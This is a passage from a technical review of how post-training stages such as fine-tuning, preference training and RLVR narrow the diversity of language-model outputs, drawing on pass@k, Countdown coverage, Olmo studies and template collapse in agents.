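| Preference training | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |

The base model's stories differed most from one another but were poor, so its effective diversity was about half that of the trained models. Between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the difference between stories fell by more than half, but quality rose enough that effective diversity barely changed. In their statistical summary, Shypula and colleagues report a large gain from reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning for stories, but their list of scores shows a gain in only four of the nine matching pairs.

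Multiplying quality by variety also lets a gain in quality offset a loss of variety. If average quality rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the product of the quality scores for a pair of stories rises 2.25-fold, so the difference between them could shrink by more than half without lowering effective diversity. Effective diversity is a reasonable measure of how useful a model is, but a steady score doesn't show that the model has kept its range of ideas.

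The valid programs also became less varied. When Shypula and colleagues compared only valid programs, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates than those with supervised fine-tuning alone. They conclude that the rise in the number of valid programs more than made up for this.

Suppose a model writes 32 programs before training and 32 after. Before training, 10 are valid and 8 of those are distinct. Afterwards, 28 are valid and 14 of those are distinct. Effective diversity rises from 25 to 44 per cent, while the distinct share of valid programs falls from 80 to 50 per cent. The trained model is better for someone who wants as many different programs as possible from 32 attempts, but it may not be better for someone who can easily discard failures and keep sampling.

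When a model writes more valid programs, the share that are distinct can fall even if its range of ideas stays the same. A model with ten equally likely ideas will produce about 6.5 of them in 10 valid programs (65 per cent distinct) and about 9.5 in 28 (34 per cent). Shypula and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the share of pairs that differ, which would average 90 per cent in both cases. The valid programs still became less varied on this measure, so their larger number does not explain the narrowing.

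Their pairwise formula is flawed when it includes failed programs, because it counts a valid program and a failed one as different. If half of 32 programs failed and the rest all did the same thing, 52 per cent of pairs would count as different.

### What many attempts reveal

Pass@k also leaves out errors, because it counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time, and RLVR changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 11 to 45 per cent, but average pass@128 falls from 96 to 50 per cent.

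Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. RLVR models did better on a single attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 per cent ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 kept falling.

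With hundreds of attempts, a model may guess the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. In school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model to 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in code, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because a program must pass every test.

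Another experiment tested whether low entropy explains the lost coverage. Raising the RLVR model's temperature until its output entropy matched that of the base model at a temperature of 0.6 improved its pass@k slightly, but the score stayed below the base model's. The higher temperature probably did not bring back the lost solutions because it makes every token less certain, including those in routine arithmetic.

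Base models don't always perform best. In Yu and colleagues' results for the 3B model, four of the six methods slightly exceeded the untrained model at 64 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts Yue and colleagues' diagnosis of standard RLVR, which learns nothing from problems the model never solves, but argues that a better-ordered curriculum can extend what a model can solve.

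Pass@k counts solved problems, so a model that always solves a problem the same way scores as well as one that uses five methods.

### Lost variety spreads to unsolved problems

Measuring only right answers leaves out the problems that a model has never solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos) studied these problems by treating a whole training run as a series of attempts. A run that samples 16 answers to each problem in each of 50 passes through the data makes 800 attempts per problem, so the fair comparison is 800 attempts by the base model.

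During training, models gave fewer distinct final answers to unsolved questions than their base models did. Training on those questions should not have caused this, because when every attempt at a question fails, all the answers get the same reward and every advantage is zero. Song and colleagues conclude that becoming more certain on solved questions makes a model more certain on the others, which is plausible because the same network answers all of them.

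The two sets of unsolved questions differ, though. The base models eventually solved more, so their unsolved questions may have been harder and led to a wider range of wrong answers, which could explain some of the gap.

### A puzzle with a complete list of solutions

All of these studies have to estimate how many good answers exist. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) avoids the estimate by using Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a target number made from three or four given numbers, using each exactly once. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, a player can write 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 or 4 × 7 + 5 − 9. A program can list every solution, counting reorderings as one solution. Coverage is the share of listed solutions that a model finds in 320 attempts.

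Zhou and Li trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and tested it on 150 new puzzles.

| | Before training | Step 50 | Step 275 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 28.5% |
| pass@256 | 22.8% | 59.6% | 38.5% |
| Coverage | 9.7% | 33.7% | 11.1% |

Coverage rose and then fell. The untrained model seldom wrote its answer in the required format, so its low coverage reflects formatting failures as well as arithmetic errors. For this reason Zhou and Li start their main comparison at step 50, when coverage peaked, and report a fall of two thirds from there. Measured from the untrained model, coverage hardly changed. In a second series of models, which other developers had trained with GRPO, coverage fell from 46.7 to 26.8 per cent between steps 25 and 450.

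Some of the fall in coverage came from puzzles that the model stopped solving. But on the 58 puzzles that it solved at both steps, coverage still dropped from 56.4 to 28.6 per cent, while pass@1 rose from 11.7 to 73.7 per cent. The later model gave about 236 right answers per puzzle, compared with 37 for the earlier model, but found about half as many different solutions. Removing errors can't explain this, because coverage counts only right answers, and having more of them should have raised it.

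To find where in an answer the solutions disappear, Zhou and Li took correct solutions from their list and measured the probability the model assigned to each token. Between steps 25 and 275, tokens before the first arithmetic operation became about 90 times less probable on average, and later tokens only about 1.3 times less. An average over a long answer would mostly hide this loss because it is concentrated in a handful of tokens.

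Next they supplied the opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model finish. The share of attempts that reached a solution with the chosen opening rose from 1.8 to 21.2 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent when the same opening was followed by random arithmetic. When they supplied 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275, it succeeded 52.9 per cent of the time, so it could still carry out solutions that it no longer started. In a broader set of 276 openings that the late model never used, supplying the opening worked only 8.7 per cent of the time, so many solutions were much harder to recover.

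Asking the model for a different method raised coverage by only 1.4 points. The best of 20 sampling settings, with a temperature of 2, brought coverage to 19.4 per cent, still far below its level at step 50. Mixing some of the step-50 weights back into the later layers of the network raised coverage on 100 of the puzzles from 11.1 to 15.2 per cent without reducing accuracy.

One puzzle and two training runs on small models are limited evidence, and starting with a different step is a weaker kind of variety than using a different idea. But Zhou and Li found similar changes in ordinary mathematics. One school problem asks how many cookies a baker made the year before, given that several changes bring the number to 110. A 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct answers. In 64 attempts after RLVR, the model was right almost every time, never worked backwards,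 and set up the same forward equation 53 times.

### Accuracy without the loss

Some training methods keep more of the good answers. Zhou and Li fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on examples that showed several solutions to each Countdown puzzle. Its coverage was 70.9 per cent and its pass@1 was 33.3 per cent, compared with 26.8 per cent and 42.9 per cent for the GRPO model. Coverage rose from 47.1 per cent with one example solution per puzzle to 76.6 per cent with eight. The fine-tuned models had an advantage, because they were shown a range of solutions that a model trained with reinforcement learning has to find itself.

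*EliteReplay* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method designed to preserve different solutions, and tests it on questions about databases. Many such questions are ambiguous. "Who are our top employees?" could mean those with the most sales or those with the highest rank, and a model that has narrowed to one reading will rarely or never give the answer to the other. In 128 attempts, a model trained with GRPO covered both readings for 4.2 per cent of ambiguous questions. The best of the other methods for preserving diversity covered both for 14.2 per cent, and EliteReplay did so for 27.0 per cent.

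## Where the measures agree and where they disagree

Measures of variety usually agree on the difference between a base model and its fully post-trained version, because the change is large. They disagree more often on the difference between two later stages, when answers change in length, or when a model stops making mistakes.

### Agreement in OLMo 2

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, compared four versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RLVR. They sampled ten answers to each of 200 everyday requests and 100 NoveltyBench prompts. To measure variety, they counted distinct word sequences, averaged the distances between embeddings, and calculated a new score from how well the answers predict one another.

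For the new score, a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, reads the ten answers one after another. The software records how surprising the last answer is after the other nine, in bits per byte of text, and averages this over 25 random orders. If the answers repeat one another, the last one is easy to predict. Random characters would be surprising too, so Khoriaty and colleagues multiply by a coherence term that shrinks when the answers look implausible on their own:

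D = 2^(−h) × s

Here h is the average surprise of an answer read alone, and s is the surprise of the last answer read after the other nine. Suppose h is 1 bit per byte, which makes the coherence term 0.5. If s is 0.9 bits per byte, the score is 0.45. If the answers are near-copies and s drops to 0.2, the score is 0.10.

| | Everyday requests | NoveltyBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
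| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After preference training | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After RLVR | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 63 to 76 per cent of the total fall, and RLVR for about 5 per cent or less. The other two measures moved the same way. Their rank correlations with the new score were positive on both sets of prompts, and one was 0.83. But these correlations pool all four versions, which differ so much that the correlations could be high even if the measures disagreed about which prompts had narrowed most.

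The score is harder to interpret because its maximum depends on how conventional the prose is. Ten completely unrelated answers score at most about 0.53, and only if each averages about 1.4 bits per byte. Unrelated answers in conventional prose, at 0.5 bits per byte, would score 0.35. So the score could fall from 0.48 to 0.35 because the prose became more conventional, without the answers becoming more alike. But Khoriaty and colleagues found that the later versions' answers were more predictable than the base model's at every position from the second on, which suggests that resemblance between answers caused much of the fall.

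Their comparison also covers mostly the openings of answers, because they stopped each answer at 100 tokens and then cut all 40 answers to a prompt to the length of the shortest. They dropped 111 of the 300 prompts because the shortest answer was under 50 bytes, or roughly ten words. Post-trained Llama 2 answers overlapped most at the beginning and end, so scores for whole answers might have fallen less. The new score still fell at each stage when they kept all 300 prompts and left the answers uncut.

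Yang and colleagues found that token entropy in OLMo 2 fell more after supervised fine-tuning than after preference training. The results for wording and meaning in that model show the same pattern, though they came from different prompts.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports similar agreement for replies in Reddit conversations. In every pair of models, the base model's replies were less alike than the instruction-tuned model's, both in wording (self-BLEU) and in meaning (a similarity score from contextual embeddings).

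### Wording and meaning in Olmo 3

The measures of wording and meaning disagreed for Olmo 3, the next generation of the same family. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested topics. They sampled 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, usually for 500 prompts per task, and removed the reasoning text before measuring. They measured variety of wording with EAD and variety of meaning with embedding diversity and the Vendi score, and used an entailment classifier to measure disagreement. They did not measure token entropy.

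The versions followed three training routes from one base model. The Think versions learned to reason from worked answers by two other models. The Instruct versions started from the fine-tuned Think model, then trained on another 2.2 million examples, which came from more sources and had no reasoning text. Six RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. These are the shares of the base model's embedding diversity that remained after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks:

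| | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 62% | – |
| After preference training | 34% | 39% | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% | 93% |

Think and Instruct ended with nearly the same amount of variety, but they lost it at different stages. The Instruct model's extra fine-tuning raised embedding diversity from 38 to 62 per cent of the base model's level, so fine-tuning can restore variety as well as remove it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase to the wider range of sources in the new data. That is plausible, but the new data also differed in other ways, such as lacking reasoning text.

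The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety but gained less in quality. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97 per cent for the final Think and Instruct models. The type of reward also affected how much variety remained. The version trained to follow instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's embedding diversity, and one trained on code kept 88 per cent.

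Between the base model and the final Think model, embedding diversity fell on all 15 tasks. The wording score rose on ten of them and fell on the other five.

| Task | Wording (EAD) | Meaning (embedding diversity) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.23 → 0.80 | 0.54 → 0.20 |
| Contested topics | 0.24 → 0.74 | 0.41 → 0.09 |
| News summaries | 0.37 → 0.59 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| One-sentence summaries | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.45 → 0.09 |
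| School mathematics | 0.45 → 0.32 | 0.17 → 0.05 |
| Short Python programs | 0.59 → 0.46 | 0.29 → 0.09 |

Wording and meaning narrowed together on school mathematics, algebra and two of the three code tasks. Jin and colleagues found that n-gram diversity closely follows token entropy on mathematics, but this correlation may not hold for stories, where wording and meaning can move in opposite directions.

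Some of the divergence on stories may come from the measures. EAD over-corrects for length, so longer answers can raise it. Karouzos and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain their results, but the lengths they list are averages over all 13 models for each task, so they don't show whether the trained versions wrote more than the base model. The low temperature may also have made the base model repeat itself. At the base model's recommended settings, a temperature of 1 with a top-p of 0.7, its wording score for stories rose from 0.23 to 0.36, still less than half the Think model's 0.80.

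The embedding score has the opposite weakness. It uses the same encoder as Su and colleagues, which is limited to 384 tokens, and the stories averaged about 700 words. Unless Karouzos and colleagues split the stories into parts, the embedding score covers less than half of a typical story, while the wording score covers all of it. But wording and meaning also diverged in the news summaries, which averaged only 120 words and fit within the limit. The divergence is therefore probably real, although its size on long stories is uncertain.

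### What reinforcement learning did to each measure

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the Think model's wording more uniform and its meaning slightly more varied. Their scores for the eight tasks in summarising, following instructions, stories and conversation partly support this. The wording score fell on all eight, by 0.01 to 0.06, while embedding diversity rose on seven, but only by 0.03 or less.

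The disagreement score is 1 when two answers neither support nor contradict each other, higher when they contradict, and lower when one entails the other. It fell on all eight tasks during the same stage, so the answers contradicted each other less often even as their embeddings moved slightly apart. Because the changes are so small and the two measures of meaning disagree, it isn't clear that meaning became more varied.

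The disagreement score also barely changed in some of the cases where diversity fell most. On contested topics, the Think model lost 78 per cent of the base model's embedding diversity, but its disagreement score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04. Karouzos and colleagues note that a score above 1 could mean either a real range of opinions or incoherence. The classifier also compares the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of another, the second with the second, and so on, so two answers that make the same points in a different order could look unrelated and score close to 1.

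In the Instruct model, reinforcement learning reduced embedding diversity on most tasks. The biggest loss was on school mathematics, where this stage removed 37 per cent of the base model's diversity.

### How much of the loss was errors

On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues found these changes in embedding diversity between the base model and the final Instruct model:

| Task | All answers | Right answers only | Share of the fall that remains among right answers |
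|---|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The last column is the fall among right answers divided by the fall among all answers. Karouzos and colleagues report somewhat lower shares in their text: 83 per cent for instructions, 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics and less than 10 per cent for HumanEval. The two calculations differ widely only for MBPP, where the paper reports 38 per cent. By either calculation, better accuracy explains some of the narrowing on every task but rarely all of it.

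The HumanEval figure is the least reliable. With 16 attempts at each problem, the base model solved only about 23 of the 164 (14 per cent). Measuring variety requires at least two right answers to the same problem, so the base model's score covers 23 problems at most, and probably the easiest ones. The Instruct model solved 98 per cent, so its score covers nearly the whole set.

Variety also falls when programs are compared by structure instead of by embeddings. The average structural difference between two correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for the final Think model, where 1 means they share no parts.

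Variety also affects how much accuracy a model gains from voting, which means taking the most common of its 16 answers. On school mathematics, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent but the Think model's only from 93.0 to 93.4, though the Think model had little room to improve. Karouzos and colleagues link the gain from voting to variety among right answers. But solutions that reach the same number by different methods all count as votes for that number, so the gain should depend more on whether the wrong answers are scattered or concentrated on one mistake.

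### Steady entropy with reasoning that ignores the prompt

Token entropy can also stay high while a model's reasoning stops depending on the question. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied this in language models that they trained as agents. An agent acts over several turns, for example by moving boxes in a puzzle or searching an online shop, and writes some reasoning before each action. They divide the variety of that reasoning into two parts, with the same identity that separates characters from the variety within each character:

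H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is the prompt, which includes everything the agent has seen so far, and Z is the reasoning text. H(Z | X) is how much the reasoning varies for a given prompt, which token entropy tracks. I(X; Z) is the mutual information between prompt and reasoning, or how much the reasoning reveals about the prompt.

Suppose an agent faces eight equally likely puzzles. At first, it reasons about each puzzle using one of two equally likely texts, and no two puzzles share a text. After training, it draws on the same 16 all-purpose texts for every puzzle.

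| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Variety within a prompt | 1 bit | 4 bits |
| Dependence on the prompt | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Total variety of reasoning | 4 bits | 4 bits |

Entropy rose from 1 bit to 4, which an engineer who logged nothing else might mistake for more exploration. Wang, Gui and colleagues call this failure template collapse, in which outputs vary within a prompt but little across prompts. Kirk and colleagues found roughly the reverse for RLHF, which reduced variety within prompts more than across them.

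To estimate how much the reasoning depends on the prompt, they take a batch of prompts with several reasoning texts for each and calculate the probability of every text under every prompt. Each text contributes its log-probability under its own prompt minus the logarithm of its average probability across all the prompts. For example, if there are two prompts and a text has a log-probability of −5 under its own and −9 under the other, the logarithm of its average probability is −5.675, so it contributes 0.675 nats. A text equally likely under both prompts would contribute nothing. They divide each contribution by the length of the text and average the results.

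This estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of prompts. Their standard batch had eight, so the maximum was 2.08 nats per text. They also report a simpler measure, retrieval accuracy, which is the share of texts that are more probable under their own prompt than under any other in the batch. With eight prompts, it would be 12.5 per cent if the reasoning ignored the prompt completely.

Most of the experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for up to 400 updates. Without a countermeasure, retrieval accuracy dropped early, before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. The paper's summary describes entropy as stable, but in the training curves it spiked as retrieval accuracy fell.

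Averaging may explain some of this steadiness. The agents' reasoning became shorter in all eight environments where its length was tracked, so entropy averaged per token can understate the loss of variety within each prompt.

They then varied the strength of the entropy bonus, of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and of their own remedy, and correlated each measure with the success rate across runs. The best version of the mutual information estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. Token entropy was therefore a very weak predictor of success, and the new measure was a moderate one.

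The paper attributes template collapse to a weak learning signal when all the attempts at a prompt earn about the same reward. The entropy bonus and the penalty for drifting act equally strongly on every prompt, so they dominate the update in these cases and favour reasoning that would suit any prompt. The remedy is to update only on prompts where rewards varied. With this filter, peak success on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, rose from 12.9 to 28.9 per cent, and the average over four tasks from 67.6 to 74.5 per cent.

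A separate set of Sokoban runs shows why dependence on the prompt can't be the only check:

| Method | Peak success | Retrieval accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.17 | 0.54 | 2.76 |
| Filter by reward variance, standard rule | 0.38 | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| Filter by reward variance, threshold rule | 0.45 | 0.36 | 3.01 |
| Filter by length of reasoning | 0.16 | 0.91 | 1.65 |

The most successful run had the lowest retrieval accuracy of the four, and the run with the highest was no better than the one with no filter. An agent can raise its retrieval accuracy without playing well, for example by copying the puzzle into its reasoning before choosing a bad move, which makes the text easy to match to its prompt. Low retrieval accuracy is therefore a reason to read the reasoning texts, but it doesn't prove that the model is failing.

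Raising entropy directly doesn't seem to help much either. *DyJR* (2026) tested an entropy bonus with GRPO, at only one strength. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 29.7 per cent with the bonus and 29.8 without it, compared with 34.1 for a method that preserves recent successful solutions.

### No study covers every level

No published study seems to have followed token entropy, variety of meaning and variety of characters through one training run. The closest evidence combines two studies of Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in wording and meaning in the Instruct model after each stage, and Kumar and colleagues counted default characters in the same versions. Embedding diversity fell at every stage on average, while the effective number of characters fell or rose depending on the judge. All the judges found that the final model gave far fewer Stoic replies than people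 do, so the share of one important character may be easier to measure reliably than the overall spread of characters.

The two studies used different prompts, temperatures and answer lengths, and neither reported token entropy. Saha and colleagues measured variety of meaning before and after RLVR, but not range of characters. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether token entropy falls before, after or without a loss of characters. The Olmo 3 versions are public, so researchers could get much of the missing evidence by running all the measures on one set of sampled answers.

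### Reading a set of results

Until someone does that, readers have to interpret whichever measures a study reports. The table gives the most likely explanation for each common pattern and a check that would confirm it or rule it out.

| Pattern | Most likely meaning | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy falls, and so does variety of meaning among right answers | The model uses fewer ideas or methods | Count distinct strategies in equal numbers of right answers from each checkpoint |
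| Token entropy and overall variety of meaning fall, but variety among right answers holds steady | The model makes fewer mistakes | Compare pass@k at a high k, such as 64 or more |
| Token entropy falls, but variety of meaning holds steady on open-ended prompts | The model has lost wordings, not ideas | Group answers by meaning and compare the wordings within each group |
| Token entropy falls while answers get longer | The same choices are spread over more tokens | Cut answers to equal length, or multiply the pooled average by the average length |
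| Token entropy holds steady or rises, but variety of meaning falls | The model expresses fewer ideas in more ways | Measure semantic entropy on prompts with many acceptable answers |
| Token entropy holds steady, but reasoning looks alike across prompts | Template collapse | Score each reasoning text against other prompts, then check the success rate |
| Wording becomes more varied while embedding diversity falls | The same ideas in new words, or longer answers | Cut answers to equal length and compare them sentence by sentence |
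| Embedding diversity rises while quality falls | Some answers are incoherent | Measure variety only among acceptable answers |
| Variety of meaning holds steady, but one default character takes over | The default has narrowed, and the character range is unknown | Assign many characters and label the results with at least two judges |
| Assigned characters move further apart | A wider range, or less consistent characters | Ask each character the same question several times and compare the variation within and between characters |
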